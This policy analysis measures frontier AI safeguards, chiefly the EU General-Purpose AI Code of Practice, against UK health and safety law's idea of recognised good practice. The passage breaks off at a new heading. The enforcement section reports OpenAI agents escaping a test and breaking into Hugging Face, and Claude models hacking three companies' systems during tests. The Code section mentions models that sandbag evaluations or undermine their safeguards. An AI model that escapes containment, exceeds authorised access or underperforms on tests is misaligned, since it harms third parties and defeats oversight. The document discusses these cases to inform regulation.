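# Candidate sources of recognised good practice for frontier AI safeguards

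## How UK safety law uses codes, guidance and standards

In British health and safety law, recognised good practice means the standards for controlling a risk that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has judged to satisfy the law when a business applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Parliament usually sets a general duty to reduce risk and leaves codes, guidance and technical standards to supply the detail, such as which valve to fit to a boiler and how often to test it.

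Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such body of practice, but governments, standards organisations and AI companies have published many documents about safeguards. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that reduce the chance or severity of serious harm from a model, including measures that protect it from theft. Some of the documents might do for AI what recognised good practice does for boilers. Judging which ones requires understanding how the British system works, which HSE explains in unusual detail in its guidance for inspectors.

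### Weighing risk against cost

Much of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 depends on the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The two mean essentially the same thing, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its newer staff.

The courts have said little about either. The key case is still Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In a passage that HSE reproduces in its principles for inspectors, Lord Justice Asquith described the owner weighing the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets the duty by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker held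 in the same case that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure only if its benefit B exceeds its cost C. Under ALARP the firm must adopt the measure unless C is greater than k × B, where k is what HSE calls the proportion factor. Since the disproportion must be gross, k is always well above one. HSE believes k should rise with the risk, though no court has settled the point, and HSE has no formula for its value. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real decisions fall between the two and call for judgement.

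HSE disregards the size and finances of the duty-holder (the person or company with the legal duty), so a start-up and a large company face the same test. HSE also holds that the judgement should reflect how many people could die at once, because society is more concerned about one accident that kills ten people than about ten accidents that kill one person each.

### Where good practice comes in

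Repeating that weighing for every risk would be impractical, so in most cases an inspector compares what the business does with relevant good practice. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), the fullest statement of the policy, inspectors expect good practice as a minimum and may accept it as all or part of the demonstration that a risk is ALARP.

HSE decides what counts as good practice by consensus, after discussion with employers, trade associations, other government departments, trade unions, safety professionals and suppliers. Those discussions cover the risk, the cost, the technical feasibility of the controls and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a business that adopts the resulting good practice does not have to weigh these factors explicitly itself. HSE stresses that the business's legal duty is unchanged.

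Some hazards have no relevant good practice, and HSE gives new technology as an example. The business must then follow whatever practice does apply, consider whether it could do more, and work from first principles to weigh the risk reduction from each further measure against the sacrifice it would require. The duty is just as strict in these cases, but compliance is harder to show or dispute because both sides must argue from estimates of risk.

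HSE observes that risk estimates are generally most uncertain for unlikely events with severe consequences. For high-consequence hazards, it gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. An AI developer that claimed a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic misuse, with no record of failures to support the figure, would be unlikely to persuade an inspector who applied that rule. The inspector would want to know what measures the developer had in place and what to compare them with.

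### The ladder of sources

HSE ranks its sources of good practice only roughly. It treats the top two types as good practice outright. The others count only if HSE recognises them, and it does not rank them against one another.

| Source | Standing with HSE |
|---|---|
| Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs) | Good practice, with a special status in criminal proceedings |
| HSE's own guidance | Good practice, without the special status |
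| Guidance from other government departments | HSE may recognise it |
| Standards from British, European and international standards bodies | HSE may recognise them |
| Guidance agreed by a body that represents a sector, such as a trade federation or professional institution | HSE may recognise it |
| Unwritten but well-defined and established practice in a sector | HSE may recognise it if it meets the conditions for recognition |

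An ACOP gets its legal force from sections 16 and 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. HSE approves the code with the consent of the Secretary of State, after consulting the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate. A business that follows the code does enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. Departing from the code is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors charge a business with breaching a safety duty and prove that it did not follow a relevant provision of the code, the court must treat the breach as proved on that matter unless the business shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

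Ordinary guidance has no such effect. HSE says that following its guidance is not compulsory, that those who follow it will normally do enough to comply with the law, and that inspectors may refer to it.

Section 16 also lets HSE approve a code that someone else wrote, in whole or in part. A frontier AI regulator with the same power could approve just one chapter of, say, the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. HSE could not do this for AI in general, because it can approve only codes that give practical guidance on the safety duties in the 1974 Act and related provisions.

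### Good practice and best practice

HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. Companies may exceed the minimum to meet corporate responsibility goals, because they have agreed extra controls with their staff, or because they like to be the best. HSE keeps the two terms separate because deciding whether something is safe enough is a different exercise from seeking continual improvement. If inspectors combined them, the most cautious or richest firm in each industry would in effect set the legal minimum for the others. A standard does not become reasonably practicable for everyone just because a few firms have adopted it, and HSE tells inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A company may even relax its own higher standard to the accepted one.

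What counts as good practice can change. In its *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which deals with design, HSE accepts that when some duty-holders achieve a higher standard, it is reasonable to challenge others in similar activities on whether that standard is now, in effect, good practice. This is in slight tension with the instruction not to enforce what only a few firms do. The two are consistent if HSE can ask whether the higher standard is good practice but enforces it only once it is recognised as such. HSE also expects a new facility to carry no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions, so best practice puts more pressure on designers than on operators of old plant.

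The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice or reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the same approach applied to AI, a weak measure would not become adequate just because every laboratory used it. Nor would laboratories be bound by a rival's policy just because it was the strictest.

### What HSE looks for before it recognises a practice

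Before HSE recognises a practice, it must satisfy itself on several points. First, whoever drew up the practice should have weighed, where relevant, the risk to individuals, the risk of many deaths at once, wider public concern, the benefits and sacrifices involved, the technical feasibility of the controls and the level of control they achieve.

The practice should also rely as much as possible on inherent safety, the elimination of hazards, the avoidance of risk and physical engineering controls at source, and as little as possible on procedures and personal protective equipment. For example, a factory that stops using a solvent no longer depends on workers remembering to lock it away. A rough equivalent for AI would rank a model that never acquired a dangerous capability above a filter that blocks requests for it, and the filter above an instruction that staff should review suspicious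 accounts. HSE has made no such ranking, and the place of a given AI safeguard on the scale is debatable.

The remaining conditions are that the practice has a clearly defined scope, including the circumstances where it is relevant, and that it can be specified clearly, either in writing or as a well-defined and established practice of the sector.

A business may use a different approach from recognised good practice, but HSE then seeks assurance that the risks are no greater than they would have been under good practice. HSE puts this more simply in its guide for new staff, where it says the alternative must be at least as effective. A business can show this only if it knows how much protection the standard approach provides. That requirement causes much of the difficulty in applying the system to AI, because a document may recommend red-teaming (organised attempts to make a model misbehave)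 without indicating how much risk a given amount of it removes.

HSE defines high hazards as situations that could harm large numbers of people in a single event. It warns that meeting good practice may not be enough for these hazards when the circumstances do not fall fully within the practice's scope, and that the duty-holder may need additional measures. HSE gives a five-step procedure for such cases, which begins with a review of accident scenarios and ends with the adoption of every further measure that is reasonably practicable. It also wants designers of complex facilities to consider the risks of the whole, because integrating separate systems can increase the risk, and a plant may be unsafe even if all its components meet their standards. The extreme harms that people fear from frontier AI would mostly affect many people in a single event, so a developer that had complied with every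 recognised document would still have to ask what else it could do.

### The Legionella code

HSE's code *Legionnaires' disease* (2013), series code L8 and now in its fourth edition, shows how specific such a floor can be. Legionnaires' disease is a potentially fatal pneumonia that people usually catch by inhaling small droplets of contaminated water. The bacteria occur in rivers and lakes, usually in low numbers, but become dangerous when they multiply in cooling towers, showers and spa pools. HSE prints the ACOP text in bold and the guidance in ordinary type so that readers can tell which sentences have the special legal status.

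The bold text begins with a risk assessment by a competent person. If the assessment shows a reasonably foreseeable risk, the duty-holder should avoid using water systems that lead to exposure, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing that, it needs a written scheme of control. The scheme should include an up-to-date plan of the system, the precautions, the checks that will show whether they work, the frequency of those checks, and what to do if the scheme proves ineffective. Precautions should, where appropriate, include avoiding water temperatures between 20 °C and 45 °C, avoiding stagnation and keeping the system clean. The duty-holder must keep dated monitoring records for at least five years. This sequence reflects HSE's recognition conditions because it puts removing the hazard before procedures.

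The exact working temperatures are in a separate document. HSE's *Legionnaires’ disease* (2014), Part 2 of the technical guidance HSG274, sets them for hot and cold water systems:

- Businesses should store hot water at 60 °C or above.
- Hot water should reach 50 °C at the outlets within one minute, or 55 °C in healthcare premises.
- Cold water should stay below 20 °C where possible.

These figures are still current. HSE revised only Part 1, on evaporative cooling, for the second edition of *Legionnaires' disease, HSG 274* (2024). HSE's *Managing legionella in hot and cold water systems*, a page for health and social care providers updated in January 2026, gives the same storage and distribution temperatures and the biology behind them: the bacteria multiply between 20 °C and 45 °C, lie dormant below that range and do not survive above 60 °C.

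HSE also tells the business where and how often to check water temperatures. The hot water cylinder should be checked monthly, as should the "sentinel" outlets, the ones nearest to and furthest from each tank or cylinder. The cold tank should be checked at least every six months. Under HSE's *Hot and cold water systems – things to consider*, the tester runs a cold tap for two minutes and checks that the water is below 20 °C. An inspector could repeat any of these checks with a thermometer and the logbook, without relying on the owner's opinion of the system.

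Temperature is a proxy for whether the water contains dangerous numbers of bacteria. HSE explains in L8 why it does not rely on testing for the bacteria alone. Legionella is technically difficult to detect reliably, a negative result does not guarantee its absence, and a positive one may not mean that the controls have failed, since the bacteria are present in almost all natural water sources. The practice therefore specifies temperature, which is easy to measure and has a well-understood link to the harm. AI developers have a severe version of this testing problem, because a safety test that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. They also mostly lack a proxy with a well-understood link to the harm.

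The split between code and guidance has legal consequences. A hotel that stores its hot water at 57 °C departs from HSG274, but that alone does not shift the burden of proof under section 17. A hotel that keeps its water at 40 °C goes against the bold text of L8. If prosecutors charged it with a relevant breach, it would probably have to show that it controlled the risk in some other way, such as copper and silver ionisation or chlorine dioxide treatment. HSE's *Hot and cold water systems* allows these alternatives if the business can demonstrate effective control and keeps up its inspection, cleaning, monitoring and records.

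### The missing regulator

Frontier AI has no equivalent of L8, and nobody in Britain can approve one. No UK body now recognises good practice for frontier AI, and no UK statute specific to frontier AI appears to be in force as of early December 2026.

The government's progress has been uneven. At the start of October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament grants these powers, they would go some way towards creating an enforcer. HSE's system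 also depends on a duty that the practice must satisfy, and on someone responsible for deciding which practice satisfies it.

The latest policy statement is mostly about requests and international negotiation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued the day after Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026, he asks AI companies to be transparent and responsible. He also offers them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, the government's specialist body. The Institute is to publish details of new international standards, "for discussion", before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants countries to agree a compact on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27–28 November 2027. Standards from the Institute could one day rank high among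 British sources of good practice, but at present there is only a promise to publish details for discussion.

Existing law arguably covers some of this already. Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects people other than employees from risks to their health and safety that arise from the way an employer conducts its business. HSE reads "undertaking", the Act's word for that business, simply as an enterprise. A lawyer could argue that section 3 applies to a developer based in Britain whose model helped someone to hurt members of the public. However, HSE expects duty-holders to consider only causes of harm that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control. A developer would contest both points, and only a court could settle the matter. Even if the argument succeeded, the court would have no recognised practice against which to measure the developer. For now, the comparison with HSE's system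 is an analogy, used to consider how a regulator with HSE's habits would judge the available documents if it had a frontier AI duty to enforce.

### Three tests for a candidate

Authority is the force that a document has because a legislature, regulator or court gives effect to it. This test comes almost directly from HSE's text, which makes recognition part of the definition of good practice and places the ACOP above everything else because of its effect in court. A document's authority depends on who gives effect to it and in which country, whether a developer that ignores it faces a fine, a reversed burden of proof, questions from an official or nothing, whether following it gives any legal protection, whether it is in force, and whether its author can drop it at will. Counting a document's force under foreign law is an addition to HSE's scheme. A rule that binds developers in the EU or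 California has no automatic standing with a British regulator, but it is evidence that a public authority has examined the practice and thought it fit to impose.

Specificity is the extent to which a document names measures and performance levels that an outsider could check. HSE's own conditions are looser. They require a defined scope and a clear specification, and a practice could meet both without including any numbers. The stricter definition used here is based on HSG274. Applying it means checking which models, harms and stages of development the document covers and what the developer must do. It then means checking how well the measure must work, on what test and how often, whether someone outside the company could run that test, and what must happen when the result is bad. The answers also determine whether there is anything definite to compare an alternative with under the rule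 on equivalent alternatives.

Precise figures can go out of date quickly in a fast-changing field. The temperature at which legionella dies will not change, but a method of attacking a model's safeguards may be only a few months old, and a figure that was demanding when it was set could be meaningless months later. HSE partly addresses this problem by putting lasting requirements in the approved code, which it can revise only after consultation and with ministerial consent, and detailed figures in guidance that it can update separately. In 2024, for example, it updated Part 1 of HSG274 without changing the 2013 code. A single candidate for AI therefore need not be strong on both authority and specificity. A vague text with legal force could work alongside a precise text without it, if the first gives developers a reason to follow the second.

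HSE's other conditions are to balance sacrifice against benefit and to prefer eliminating a hazard to controlling it by procedure. They apply when comparing the merits of particular safeguards, and are little help in deciding whether to consider a document as a possible source of good practice.

HSE's list does not include independence, which means that those who write the document and those who apply it are free from the companies it would be used to judge. HSE is willing to recognise guidance from trade federations, and according to Designing Buildings' *HSG 274 Legionnaires' disease, Technical guidance*, industry groups developed HSG274 itself. This causes little difficulty for water systems, because HSE exercises its own judgement between drafting and enforcement, which makes up for any independence the drafters lack. HSE publishes the guidance under its own name and can decline to recognise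 a trade body's text. A change to an approved code also goes out to consultation, as the revision of L8 did in 2013, and needs a minister's consent.

The companies that build frontier models would bear the cost of a stricter standard, so they have an obvious incentive to call what they already do good practice. HSE guards against this by refusing to treat a practice as good just because it is universal. Where no regulator does this, readers have to give a document's origin weight that it would not need in HSE's system.

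A strict rule of independence could favour authors who know less, because most of the knowledge about how AI safeguards fail sits inside AI companies. HSG274 gives this concern some support, since industry drafting there produced a precise and usable standard. The test should therefore be who controls a document, and company engineers' contributions alone should not count against it. The relevant questions are who wrote the text, who paid for the work, who had the final say, and whether a company within its scope could block a requirement or rewrite it alone. It also matters who checks compliance, whether the company chooses and pays the checker, and whether anyone with opposed interests could object before publication. A document that does poorly on these questions may still contain good engineering, but it needs support from a source outside the industry before anyone treats it as a minimum.

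## The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Union already has something close to an approved code for frontier AI. Its AI Act of 2024 puts general duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") deals with safeguards for frontier AI. It concerns the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

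CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described the Code that month as a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations outside Europe. HSE also treats good practice as a minimum, so the Code is an obvious first candidate.

### Who wrote it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, organised the drafting. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, describes an eleven-month process led by 13 scientists. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed in workshops and in writing over four rounds of drafting. Nine of the 13 scientists drafted and put their names to the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The three chairs were Matthias Samwald,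 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), issued in March, the drafters left out key performance indicators, made the reporting commitments more precise instead, and told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final version. That draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final Code has ten. The lower count is weak evidence of how strict the Code is, since one commitment can contain several measures. Leaving out the indicators mattered more, because they were the most likely place to set performance levels.

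Some members of the European Parliament thought industry had too much influence over the last stage of drafting. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2025), they objected to last-minute removals and to model providers seeing the final draft. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, criticised the concessions. Meanwhile, technology companies complained that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome.

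The Commission does not appear to have answered the complaint about access directly. The nearest thing to a reply is a statement issued with the Code by its chairs and vice-chairs, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The chairs and vice-chairs, who drafted the Code, describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, but they do not say who saw the text early.

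HSE also consults industry, so company comments on drafts of the Code would not disqualify it as a source of good practice. No company could veto the Code, but a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign. This gave them bargaining power that a British factory owner lacks when HSE revises an approved code.

### Legal effect

The duties are in Article 55 of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* summarises them as state-of-the-art model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reporting of serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that set out these duties in more detail. In the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) paraphrase, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, should aim to ensure that codes cover at least the duties in Article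 55 and those in Article 53, which apply to all general-purpose models.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission concluded that the Code met the adequacy requirements of Article 56(6). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the AI Board was to make its own assessment, and the Commission says the Board has since agreed. A public authority has therefore examined and endorsed the Code, which no British regulator has done for any AI document.

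The endorsement means that providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing. For providers that adhere to the Code, the Commission will concentrate on checking their adherence. Providers that do not adhere to it must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" against the Code, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

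However, the Code's first objective includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The French law firm UGGC Avocats tells clients in *AI Act* that adherence should bring a presumption of compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that the Code provides no legal certainty. The caveat supports Crowell & Moring's reading, and the Commission promises signatories only more certainty than other routes to compliance would give them.

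A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it an actual legal presumption of conformity with an EU law. Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission would then have to show that a company following the standard had not complied with a duty the standard covered.

| | Approved Code of Practice (UK) | The Code (EU) | Harmonised standard (EU) |
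|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Every duty-holder within its scope | Companies that sign, and indirectly those that do not | Companies that choose to use it |
| Effect of following it | Enough to comply on the matters it covers | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, open to challenge | Presumption of conformity on the duties it covers |
| Effect of not following it | In a prosecution, the defendant must prove that it complied another way | The company must show other adequate means | The company must show compliance another way |
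| Can a company leave? | No | Yes, at any time | Yes |

A company that does not sign the Code still has to explain itself by comparison with it, so for that company the Code works rather like an approved code in Britain. However, the Commission set out the expectation of a gap analysis in guidance, and could drop it more easily than Parliament could repeal section 17 of the 1974 Act.

The Code's update process is a further weakness. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but it then has to invite signatories to sign the new text, so a developer could accept the 2025 version and refuse a stricter one. By contrast, HSE's revisions to an approved code apply to everyone.

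The Act sets the penalties. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash, 2026) gives the maximum fine for inadequate safety precautions as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### From framework to release

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which ties levels of risk to the safeguards the company would apply at each level. The framework must also estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest level any of them has reached so far, and describe whether governments or other outsiders have any say in the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It reviews the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it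 has grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate.

The next step is to identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also search for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each risk could happen.

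The provider then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, mapping how harm could occur, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. The tests must draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and must account for the possibility that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a probability range or a sum in euros.

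The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written itself. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company also adds a safety margin, whose size it chooses, to allow for mistakes in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers defeat. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may keep developing, selling or using the model. If not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

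Under ALARP, a British duty-holder can stop adding measures only when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, whereas a signatory to the Code can stop once the risk is acceptable by the signatory's own criteria. The Code is stricter on cost, because a signatory cannot leave a risk above that level just because reducing it would be too expensive. Small and medium-sized signatories may also put less detail in their reports, a concession to size that HSE does not make.

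#### Outside evaluators

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already qualified as a safe reference. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

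Evaluators count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. The company still selects them, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office. The definition leaves unclear whether a fee for the work would count as financial dependence.

The Code gives outsiders more access after a model's release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This would let critics check some of a company's claims without a contract from it.

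#### Reports to the AI Office

The company documents all this work in a Model Report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must justify accepting the risks and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and include its test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the Code does not require its approval before release.

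When something goes wrong, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

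A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved. It must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These deadlines are specified as well as anything in HSE's legionella guidance, because anyone with the relevant dates can tell whether a company met them.

### Safeguards without a performance level

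The Code has no such figures for how well safety measures must work. Under Measure 5.1, signatories must implement safety mitigations that are "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. Eight kinds of example follow:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
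- training the model to refuse certain requests
- opening access in stages, for example to vetted users first
- giving other parties tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about behaviour
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safer, such as incident monitoring
- other emerging methods, such as defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards

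The safeguards listed in Measure 5.1 are only examples, and they are in no order of preference. A company could satisfy the measure with other safeguards. HSE looks for practices that eliminate a hazard at source before relying on procedures, but Measure 5.1 does not rank removing dangerous material from the training data above filtering a finished model's answers.

Suppose a developer installs a filter to block requests for help with making nerve agents, and skilled testers get past it once in every 200 attempts. The Code does not determine whether that is good enough. The developer must assess the filter with at least state-of-the-art techniques, considering whether it works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The developer then uses the results in deciding for itself whether the risk is acceptable. An inspector can check a hotel's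 stored hot water against the recommended 60 °C, but an official reading the developer's Model Report would have only the developer's own criteria for judging the filter's measured performance.

The Code does not define the level of protection that safety mitigations must provide, which also makes alternatives hard to compare. Under a recital to the Code, innovative methods merit wider adoption if a company can show that they achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. This is close to HSE's rule that an alternative must be at least as effective as good practice. The comparison is feasible for information security, because the Code's appendix on that subject lists concrete measures and the objective each must achieve.

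There is a reasonable case for leaving figures out of a document like this, because they would soon go out of date. Leaving them out matters less if someone supplies them in lower-level guidance, as HSE does beneath its approved codes.

### What "appropriate" means

The Code gives no figure, so much depends on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or even more innovative methods. "Best practice" means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best available at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

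HSE uses similar terms differently. It places best practice above the legal minimum, and the regulator decides what meets that minimum. In the Code, best practice is the lowest of the three levels, and it is defined by what the companies the Code is meant to govern accept as best, with no role for a regulator. If the leading developers all settled on the same weak filter and regarded it as the best available, the filter would fit the definition. HSE warns its inspectors against inferring that a measure is adequate because an industry has settled on it.

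The rest of the Code partly limits this problem. An appropriate measure has to be suitable for its purpose, so a filter that plainly does not work is not appropriate, however many companies use it. A recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This encourages companies to meet the state of the art, but "often" leaves room for other exceptions, and a recital guides interpretation without being a commitment.

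The operative text requires model evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation and the framework to be at least state of the art, but Measure 5.1 requires safeguards only to be "appropriate". A company must therefore use the most advanced methods to find out how well its safeguards work, but may then rely on ordinary safeguards if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The state of the art would be an awkward legal minimum because a technique could qualify as soon as one laboratory shows that it works, before anyone has examined its cost or tried it on another company's models. The Code has no equivalent of HSE's practice of evaluating a higher standard before enforcing it.

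Measure 10.1 could help to settle some of these questions. A signatory that relies on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one must keep track of its justification for the choice and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office could compare several companies' justifications and judge for itself which practices deserve acceptance, a judgement the glossary leaves to providers. Outsiders could not easily do the same, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only so far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

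### Who has signed

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's list has 21 signatories to the full code of practice. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so its position on safeguards is the same as a full signatory's, but it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

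The list had 28 names in April 2026, according to an earlier copy from the European Commission. Eight names have since come off the list and one, AI Studio Delta, has been added. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so the change has little effect on the Code's coverage of frontier AI.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The Act's duties still apply to any of these companies that provides a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

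OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have signed the Code, which would help a British regulator that was considering it. These companies have already told the Commission that they will follow the Code, so they could hardly argue to the regulator that its requirements are impracticable. Their signatures are better evidence that the requirements are practicable than that they are sufficient.

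### Enforcement so far

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In its guidance for signatories, the Commission promised to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Mätzler, a lawyer representing providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that in his experience the Commission's approach up to August 2026 was very cooperative.

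According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and divides the requests into two groups. One group went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, all subjects of the Code. Such a request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

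In July, OpenAI agents had already escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the news became public, according to the Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

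In October several outlets probably overstated the AI Office's actions by reporting that it was investigating the two companies (e.g. Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

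Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, since the models were still in testing and the Act's duties apply to models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

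The Code applies earlier than this, because signatories promise to manage risk and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development before release. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made commitments that cover the testing stage, whatever a court decides about the Act. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a breach of those commitments alone, because its fines are for breaches of the Act.

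Virkkunen also revealed in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. According to a Commission spokesperson, whose account Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises, the questions concern:

- how many incidents there had been and where they affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
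- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents and answered the earlier requests, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

Her remarks show a limit of even the Code's most precise rules. The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents badly can meet every deadline and still report very little. Three policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related point in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. They argued that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify.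 They also called on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under these rules.

### Who fills in the detail

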